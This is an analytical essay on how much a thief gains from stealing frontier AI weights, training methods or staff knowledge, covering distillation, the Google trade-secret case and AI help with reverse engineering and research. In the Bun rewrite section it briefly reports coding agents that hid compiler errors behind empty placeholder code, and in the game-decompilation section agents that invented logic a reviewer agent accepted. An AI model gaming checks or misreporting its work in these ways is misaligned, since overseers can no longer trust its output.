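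Some of the larger gaps may have come from poor connections between harness and test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19 per cent with a minimal connection and 73 per cent with a full one. Weaker models also seem to need more help from the harness. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one elaborate harness beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. The paper found the opposite on more open-ended jobs, such as writing a whole program, where only strong models could make good use of a complex harness. But adding a few components to mini-SWE-agent recovered most of the advantage of a commercial-grade harness, so a competent team could probably do the same.

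On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by including an internal debugging file in a routine update (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The code ran to around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). Thousands of developers were studying copies within hours, according to VentureBeat (2026), which called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". The leak gave outsiders Anthropic's harness but not its model, since the file was about 60 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of GLM-5.2's weights.

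VentureBeat's description looks exaggerated given the later tests. If Claude Code contained something that nobody else could easily reproduce, Claude should have done much worse without it. The free harnesses might have improved by borrowing ideas from the exposed code, which would make the comparison misleading, but that can hardly explain the result for mini-SWE-agent, which is too simple to have borrowed much. Axios also stressed that the leak gave competitors a list of unreleased features, which might help a rival company but would be of little use to someone with stolen weights.

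Writing a harness therefore takes skill, but many programmers have it, and *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that the designs of Claude Code and Codex were becoming more alike. A thief who used the wrong harness could still get less value from the model. Liu and Han report that, for one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much to run as the cheapest, which would be a greater burden for a thief short of chips than for the developer. They also cite a finding that models trained on one harness's work can lose as much as 29 points when they move to another. If a company had trained a model only for its internal systems, the model might perform worse in a thief's harness, and public tests would not reveal this.

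### Age

The value of a stolen model also depends on how long the thief would otherwise have waited for one as good. Even a country with no AI programme of its own would have to wait only until open-weight developers released an equally good model.

Estimates of that wait differ. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Its latest estimate, from October 2026, is six to seven months, but only for cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months, also for cyber. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to tests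 they can see. Wang thinks Chinese developers are six to nine months behind. About seven months seems a reasonable middle figure.

Suppose a thief's own models trail the frontier by $L$ months, and it steals the newest model on the day of its release. Its own programme would have matched that model $L$ months later, so the theft helps for at most $L$ months. If a better model comes out every $R$ months, the theft keeps the thief level with the frontier for $R$ or $L$ months, whichever is shorter. If $R is shorter, the thief then falls behind the frontier again, but stays ahead of where its own programme would have been until the $L$ months are over.

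| Thief's own lag ($L$) | Time between frontier models ($R$) | Months level with the frontier | Further months ahead of its own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 | 2 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 4 | 0 |
| 7 months | 2 months | 2 | 5 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 6 | 1 |
| 24 months | 2 months | 2 | 22 |
| 24 months | 6 months | 6 | 18 |

If a thief is slow to steal the model or get it running, the first thing lost is time level with the frontier. Suppose the thief's own models are seven months behind and a new frontier model comes out every two months. A thief who steals a model as soon as it is released, but needs a month to set it up, is level with the frontier for only one month.

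A two-month interval between releases is realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with four numbered versions in between. Some were very small steps, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so a thief would not always notice that it had fallen behind. A stolen model's advantage over open models is also fairly modest. The average gap between open and closed models on the index was 8 points, about the same as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

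In August 2024, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's research on protecting model weights, thought that stealing models might still give an attacker "years of advantage" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). That estimate now looks too high for a model already on sale, because open-weight models are only months behind. It could become accurate again if developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models.

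Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag of Chinese models could also grow to up to nine months, partly because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Measures like these slow China's own programme, but they also make a stolen model useful for longer, which gives China more reason to steal one.

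Nevo was more worried about people using a stolen model to do something terrible, and for that purpose it does not matter much if the developer has a better model a few months later. The Tu-4 was also out of date when it entered service, but it could still carry an atomic bomb. Hacking is a partial exception, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit with an older one.

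### Reasons not to bother

Several of the reasons Banerjee lists for stealing weights look weak by his own account, though he describes the list as hastily written. He says a thief could not make money by selling public access to the model, because the original developer has more chips and could charge less. Another government might pay more than $100 million for a copy, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much when open-weight models are so close behind. He also thinks the weights alone would reveal little about how to train the next model.

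The argument about price is convincing for a criminal group but less so for a government, which doesn't need to make a profit. Governments can also buy access to many leading models, openly or through a front company, so stealing the weights would mainly give them privacy and freedom from the developer's rules. That could be worth a lot to an intelligence agency that wants to analyse secret documents, but very little to a ministry that wants help with translation.

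### Unreleased models

These arguments are much weaker for a model that the developer has not released, because nobody can buy access to it and no open-weight developer can train on its outputs. In the example above, if the developer withholds a finished model for three months, a thief who takes it at the start gains three more months. With a lag of seven months, the thief would be ten months ahead of its own programme, and for the first three months it would have a better model than any the developer's customers could use.

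Nolan gives the example of a powerful forthcoming Anthropic model, known internally as Mythos. A few days before the Claude Code leak, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One was a draft blog post that described the model's cybersecurity risks as unprecedented.

Banerjee agrees that an unreleased model could be a valuable target, but suspects that it would be worth much less if it didn't greatly speed up AI research. That seems too narrow, because an unreleased model that is unusually good at hacking could find weaknesses that no public model has yet helped defenders fix. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that Chinese hackers have strong incentives to steal internal models and that the government should help companies protect them. A developer that holds back a dangerous model for safety reasons also lengthens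 the period in which stealing it is most worthwhile.

### The theft in "AI 2027"

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes a theft of this kind. Dean (2025) predicts in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that China will steal Agent-2, the most advanced model of a fictional American company, in early 2027. Until then, China is about six months behind the company's internal models. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company improve its security.

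Dean also estimates how much each side's AI speeds up its own research. In December 2026, China's speed-up is three-quarters of America's. The ratio rises to four-fifths in April 2027, after the theft, then falls to two-fifths by August and one-fifth by December. Even in this scenario, China is nearly level for only a few months, although American cyberattacks on the Chinese programme account for part of the later gap.

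At a security workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 people who answered a poll agreed that a state would probably steal a leading model from an American company before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than most, but Dean's forecast of the companies' security has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the leading American company to be at about level 3 in December 2026, and the reviews reported that month placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level.

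A contributor to the forecast later explained in an online discussion why it includes only one theft. After that theft, China would be just two or three months behind, so a second would gain it little, and better security would make the attempt more expensive. This is the same reasoning as in the table, with a small $L$. According to a guess in a later comment, China would probably have stolen another model anyway.

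The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has also come to expect faster AI progress. In a November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If they are right, a model stolen in 2027 would go out of date faster than one stolen today, but a few months' advantage would matter more.

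## What it takes to build the next model from stolen material

A thief that wants to train a better model itself, instead of stealing a new one every few months, could use stolen weights, stolen documents, or the answers of models it can query. It could also hire people who have done the work before.

### What the weights show

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers. An engineer can tell from the tables' names and sizes how many layers of calculation the model has, how wide each layer is and, if the model uses different weights for different tokens, how it is divided. The inference code contains the remaining steps. An expert could also recognise some unpublished methods from the weights and code, such as a new technique for saving memory on long documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

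The stolen file does not contain the text and tasks used to train the model, or the settings that kept training stable. If the developer tried forty ways of cleaning its data and kept one, the weights hold no trace of the thirty-nine it rejected. The method it kept did affect the weights, but nobody has a reliable way to work out from them what that method was.

The attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 shows how much work remains for someone who has only a model's weights and a description of its training. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and a paper on its training methods, but not the training data or code. Hugging Face started the Open-R1 project to reconstruct the missing parts. By May 2025 it had matched one of the small models released alongside R1, mainly by training on answers generated by R1, but it had not reproduced R1 itself. Hugging Face probably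 had fewer chips to spare than DeepSeek, so missing knowledge does not explain the whole shortfall. But most thieves would not have a paper from the developer to help them.

### Stealing the methods instead

By algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mean both the ideas for training, improving and serving models and their practical implementation, but not the weights themselves, raw data, chips or anything already public. They divide insights into three categories:

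- Training insights include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power.
- Post-training insights are ways to improve a model after its basic training, often cheaply, such as rewarding it for answers that people prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable. They include harnesses, so the accidental release of Claude Code's source code exposed some insights of this kind.

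A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The same training method may exist in all of these. This makes insights hard to protect, but it also means a thief may get only some of what they need.

Insights can be worth more than any single model because they remain useful for later ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of rewarding models for answers that people prefer. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

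They would still have had to train those models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipient without enough computing power, data and engineering talent would find a stolen method hard to use, but could try to sell it to someone better equipped.

The importance of computing power can be roughly estimated. The RAND report cites research which found that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a thief steals methods that are $m$ months ahead of its own, then:

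$$E = C \times 2^{m/8}$$

Here $C$ is the thief's actual computing power, and $E$ is the amount it would have needed to do equally well with its old methods. A thief seven months behind, about the middle estimate for Chinese developers, would multiply its effective computing power by 1.8. If it had a ninth of its rival's chips, as Parrack's figure suggests for China, the theft would raise its effective computing power from 11 to about 20 per cent of the rival's. The stolen methods would have to be 25 months ahead to make up for the whole shortage of chips.

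This is only an illustration, because progress may be faster now than before 2023, and some methods help large training runs more than small ones. The formula also assumes that the thief's engineers can use the new methods as effectively as their developers, which is doubtful for a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

A simple idea is more likely to be usable once stolen. The attention mechanism, which lets a model weigh each word in a passage against the others and underlies almost all of today's language models, can be explained quickly. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an insight like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such knowledge is secret but not tacit, so a lack of practice would not stop another strong laboratory from using it for long.

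Sometimes a competitor can reproduce a method without talking to its developers, just from knowing that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. Anyone could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later. But DeepSeek already had chips, experienced staff and a strong model to start from. A company without them would have gained little from the same information.

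### The Google documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents about AI supercomputers. According to The Wire China, prosecutors alleged that he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, totaling over 14,000 pages, to a personal account, and that 105 of them were trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says they covered Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The documents mostly described the machines that train models, not the training methods, but anyone building a successor model would need similar machines.

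While still at Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young company in Beijing. In April 2023 he and its chairman presented a plan for a computing platform to three leading investment firms, and none invested. One said it needed a deeper explanation of the implementation to judge whether the plan was feasible. By then Ding had copied most or all of the documents. They may not have contained what the firm wanted, or he may have been afraid to reveal them.

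Ding then founded his own company, Zhisuan, with two full-time employees and one part-time. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, took a 7 per cent stake, for which it normally paid $300,000. At a presentation in November 2023, Ding proposed on one of his slides to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google found out about the presentation in late December, and the FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

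In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. In September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

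The start-up seems to have achieved very little. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers cited the judge's earlier finding that he never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting the company running. The lawyers wanted a light sentence, but they had little room to distort the finding because they were citing it to the judge who had made it. An expert witness for the defence also thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

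This fits the RAND argument, since Zhisuan had documents and an engineer who had worked on the technology, but little money and few staff. It is still a weak test, because the FBI intervened about six weeks after the presentation, and prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A company with thousands of chips and experienced engineers might have learned a lot from the same pages, as CXMT allegedly did from Samsung's manufacturing process.

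### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation needs no stolen files. A developer can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one as follows:

1. It prepares a large number of questions and tasks in the areas where it wants its own model to improve.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps the answers, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows.
3. It discards poor answers, for example by running the programs that the teacher wrote or checking its sums.
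4. It trains its own model, called the student, to produce the remaining answers, by adjusting its weights as in ordinary training.
5. It tests the student, finds the areas where it is still weak and prepares more questions about them.

Training a student model on the answers of another developer's teacher model is the closest parallel in AI to copying a captured aircraft, because the developer learns from a finished example without having its maker's drawings. The developer can put the teacher through as many tests as it can afford, but it sees only the answers, whereas Tupolev's engineers could take the B-29 apart. It must also already have a reasonably good model to use as the student, just as Tupolev needed an aircraft industry to make the parts.

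Someone with the teacher's weights could distil it more effectively than a customer. Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The customer usually sees only the token that the model chose, but someone with the weights can see all the probabilities. The student's error on one token is:

$$\text{error} = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

- $v$ stands for each possible next token.
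- $p(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gave it.
- $q(v)$ is the probability that the student gave it.

A customer has to set $p$ to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and to 0 for the others. Suppose the teacher gave "bomber" a probability of 60 per cent and "aircraft" 40 per cent, then wrote "bomber". Training on the text alone would teach the student that "aircraft" was wrong, while training on the probabilities would teach it that "aircraft" was nearly as good. Someone with the weights could also read the reasoning that some developers hide from customers. Stolen weights would therefore help a thief build a successor, even though they contain no instructions for building one.

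How much the student learns varies a great deal. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained fairly small models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. They improved little on tasks that the collected answers did not cover, and the paper concluded that developers would do better to improve the underlying model.

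DeepSeek had much more success in 2025 by using long worked solutions. It trained a model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen series on about 800,000 examples, most of them made with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, solved only 47 per cent. Training on worked solutions was cheaper and more effective. But DeepSeek's paper suggested that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger basic training and more trial and error.

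### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic has separately described 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts.

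Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The US agencies accept it as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The disagreement is over permission. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

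Sources also disagree over how much distillation has helped the Chinese developers. The US agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

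If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, Anthropic's 28.8 million queries would have produced about 29 billion tokens for distillation, about a thousandth of the 28.5 trillion in GLM-5's basic training. That is too little to have supplied much of a large model's general knowledge, but it could have made a big difference in the later rounds of training, which use far less data. There were 36 times as many queries as there were examples in DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen.

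Chinese developers have also done important research of their own. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, to reason by trial and error, without showing it any worked solutions. Even this was not fully independent, because DeepSeek later acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages that included answers by OpenAI's models. GLM-5 uses a method that DeepSeek published for handling long documents more efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say DeepSeek succeeded with much less computing power partly because of its algorithmic innovations, and they count distillation among these. Research and distillation are hard to separate here, because DeepSeek was distilling its own reasoning model.

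The gap might have narrowed anyway. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that reproducing an AI capability usually gets cheaper after someone has demonstrated it, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads.

Distillation therefore seems better described as "one factor among several", although it may have been the largest factor for particular skills, such as programming. A company that relied on distillation would stay at least a few months behind, because it can't distil a model until it has access to that model. The Chinese developers are about that far behind, but a company that did its own research with fewer chips could easily be too. If Chinese models fall further back after the American crackdown on distillation, that will be some evidence for the official's view, but tighter export controls could have the same effect.

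### What researchers carry with them

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his software team about Google's internal document library, and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" after someone leaves the job. Legally, a trade secret can still be protected when an engineer has memorised it, but a former employer will find it hard to prove what the engineer remembered. Showing that a rival hired someone who took secrets is not enough either. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

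AI companies pay a great deal for staff. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Meta already had a huge number of chips and could read all the published research, so it presumably thought these people had something else it needed.

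Companies may hire researchers for reasons other than their unwritten knowledge. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing saves $300 million if a researcher makes that computing 3 per cent more efficient, whether the researcher remembers a former employer's method or has a new idea. A company may also hire people partly to keep them from working for a competitor.

Knowledge gained at one company may be less useful at another. Ding's recruiter told him that one Chinese employer worried that Google's staff might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google had built most of its own infrastructure. This was only one employer's concern about one candidate, but it fits Sims's view that designers' skill depends partly on their colleagues and equipment. It also suggests that a thief might need to hire a team instead of one expert.

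Travel restrictions are also some evidence that people know things that are not in the files. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel and communication among the measures a company might need at their two highest security levels. But the Chinese authorities reportedly also feared that the United States might detain executives to use in negotiations. A government would also want to keep a researcher at home if the secret could be told in one conversation and used without any practice.

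All this evidence is indirect because it shows what employers and governments believe, and they may be wrong. Comparing how fast similar laboratories progressed with and without recruits from a leading laboratory would give better evidence, but only the companies have that information.

DeepSeek is the nearest thing to a public test. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind the company's main papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any experience at American institutions. DeepSeek therefore got close to the frontier with few people from the leading American laboratories. Its researchers may have had to rediscover a lot of unwritten knowledge, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have finished with a few colleagues from OpenAI.

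## Whether AI models can supply the missing expertise

A government that stole a capable language model could use it for technical advice. Such a model can explain a document, suggest why a process failed and write software for whoever runs it. Tupolev's engineers had to work out for themselves how the mill had treated the alloys in a captured B-29, Kurchatov could not question the scientists who had written his documents, and DeepSeek's researchers had few colleagues from the leading American laboratories to consult. A stolen model could probably provide little information about its own training, unless the developer had included internal documents in the training text, but it could draw on a great deal of published science and engineering.

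If this works, stealing a model would raise the thief's absorptive capacity. In the earlier example based on Cohen and Levinthal's formula, the weak firm could use only 5 per cent of the 150 units of outside knowledge available after the theft, so it gained 4 + 7.5 = 11.5. Suppose that advice from a model raised that share to 30 per cent. The weak firm would then gain 4 + 45 = 49. A strong firm that went from 60 to 70 per cent would gain 40 + 105 = 145, up from 130. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a model could help the weak firm more, adding 37.5 to its gain and only 15 to the strong firm's, even though the strong firm gained far more from the theft without a model.

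A thief could get much of this help by downloading an open-weight model, so stealing a model mainly adds the capabilities that open models lack.

### Copying software

Video games are an unusually clean test because copying one takes no materials or factory. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine instructions that people mostly can't read. Decompiling a game means working back from those instructions to source code that would produce them. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the administrator of decomp.dev, a website for volunteers who do this, as saying that a moderately sized game used to take years, even with several active contributors. In October 2026 the administrator announced that the site was closing. People with AI agents were overtaking the volunteers, sometimes by taking over their half-finished projects,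 and the administrator could no longer track which projects humans were leading.

AI is not the only reason for this speed. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that volunteers had put five or six years of work into many of the recently finished games, and that other software tools had improved too. It also explains that decompilation suits AI agents because they can check their own work. In the strictest kind, the new source code has to compile into a file identical to the original, byte for byte, so an agent can test each attempt and keep trying for hours without a person grading it.

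Programmer Maurice Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes his three-month project to decompile a popular shooting game with AI agents. During the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it, but no automatic test checked whether each piece matched the original. They got through about 80 per cent of the game, which started up, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had made up some of the game's logic and left out other parts, and the reviewing agent had accepted the explanations in the others' comments. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic test. By the end, 83 per cent of the game's functions (the small units that make up a program) matched the original exactly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*.

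A thief with a physical example can run something like this test, as Tupolev did when he compared Soviet parts with American ones. A thief with only documents has nothing to compare its work with until it builds the weapon, so a model could lead it a long way in the wrong direction before then, as Heumann's agents did.

The largest well-documented case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the size as 535,496 lines. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the busiest times, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025,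 so he has some interest in making the result look good, but the new version is public and Anthropic uses it in Claude Code.

Sumner supervised the agents closely. He did it roughly as follows:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
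3. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others, which had not seen the first one's reasoning, looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
5. They then fixed the program until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million separate checks.

Early on, agents disrupted one another's work in the shared files. Later, some removed compiler errors by replacing difficult code with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed these problems and changed the agents' instructions. The finished version still introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction placed inside a check, but Rust left the whole check, including the instruction, out of the finished program.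 An engineer who copies a part without knowing what it does can make the same kind of mistake.

Bun is good evidence that AI can replace much skilled labour, but weaker evidence that it can replace missing expertise. Sumner had written the original program and had once translated similar code by hand. He knew which approach to choose and could tell when an agent was cheating. A thief would be working on somebody else's program, perhaps without its tests.

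A controlled study comes closer to measuring how much AI helps people who lack the expertise. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to reverse engineer, and randomly chose which of the two each person would do with AI help. They marked each person's written explanation out of 8 and divided the mark by the minutes taken. Novices scored about 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of 98 per cent before rounding. Experts gained almost nothing from AI, and the novices' improvement left no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

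This matches the invented example above, in which the weak firm gains most, and is the opposite of what Glitz and Meyersson found for stolen documents in East Germany. But the novices already had about two years' experience on average, and finding no difference in a group this small doesn't show that they had become as good as experts. The AI also misled three participants, who reported a nonexistent security flaw it had suggested. Experts with AI were much faster on standard algorithms but took over three times as long on two pieces of code unique to the program. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, so its models were far weaker than Sumner's.

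AI help could probably shorten the time a thief needs to get a stolen model running. Adapting a model built for Google's chips to run on Huawei's is the same general kind of job as translating Bun. If the thief can compare its copy's answers with those of the official service, it also has a way to test the work. AI would save more time for an inexperienced team, which might otherwise need months, than for an experienced one, which might need a few weeks.

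### AI research

Building the next model is a harder test because nobody has a finished answer to compare with. The best evidence comes from inside the leading companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

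METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main measurement, based on an index of many tests, at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, and if the true rate is twice the old one, Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

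OpenAI's evidence is about individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finished research tasks with no human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

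The agents did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 per cent of the time. They did worst at writing code for inference and for serving models to users, where they succeeded 25 per cent of the time. A thief who had stolen an unfamiliar model without the developer's software would need to write this code most. But the 25 per cent figure probably understates a thief's chances. OpenAI needs code fast enough for hundreds of millions of users, while a thief could accept slower code and have engineers step in when an agent got stuck.

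### Would the speed-up survive a move?

A thief with a stolen model would have the same AI helper as the developer, but it would not necessarily get the same speed-up. AI can speed up the thinking and programming in a research project much more than it can speed up the experiments, which have to wait for chips. Let $L$ be the weeks of human work in a project, $W$ the weeks spent waiting for experiments, and $k$ the number of times faster the human work goes with AI. The overall speed-up is:

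$$S = \frac{L + W}{L/k + W}$$

Suppose a developer's project takes six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the work three times faster. The project shrinks from ten weeks to six, a speed-up of 1.67. A thief with a ninth of the chips would wait 36 weeks for the same experiments. AI would shorten the thief's project from 42 weeks to 38, a speed-up of only 1.11. Even an AI that did all the human work instantly would raise this to 1.17.

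In practice, a thief short of chips would run smaller experiments. If that cut its waiting time to 12 weeks, the speed-up would be 1.29, though smaller experiments are also less informative about how a large model will behave. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic had plenty of chips throughout, so we can't infer from this what AI help would do for a company with few.

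The agents need chips as well. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some used up to $23,000. At the median rate, 200 researchers would use $120 million worth of AI over 250 working days. A thief running its own copy would pay less than list price, but every chip it gave the agents would be one fewer for experiments.

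The thief's code would differ from the developer's too. The model may have practised on the developer's own systems during training, and the developer's staff have spent months learning which jobs to give it. But a well-organised thief could write its own instructions and tests, as Sumner did, and its researchers might gain more than Anthropic's if they started out less skilled. Anthropic evidently thinks that other developers could learn something from how it uses AI. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", though a company would probably be cautious about this in any case.

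A rival with a ninth of the developer's chips might work between a tenth and a third faster using a model that makes the developer two-thirds faster. This is a range because any single estimate from these figures would be a guess. The rival would still benefit from the model, but the developer's lead would widen.

### Laboratory work

An AI model can do software work and AI research itself because both happen on computers, but in a laboratory it can usually only advise the person doing the work.

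The best trial so far took place in summer 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site, randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and asked them to do a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use leading language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and those running the trial did not know which group a participant was in.

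Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that AI could still have had a fairly large effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and the biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

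Models had looked much more useful in written tests. In May 2025 Anthropic described a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, while those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. In results published a month earlier, OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 44 per cent of the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

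One reason for the gap may be that novices do not know which facts are relevant, just as von Hippel's engineers did not know at first which facts to ask for about broken machines. The model receives only the details that a novice in the laboratory notices and thinks to mention. The writer of a test question has already picked out the relevant details, a step that may require experience. Novices may also understand good advice but carry it out clumsily.

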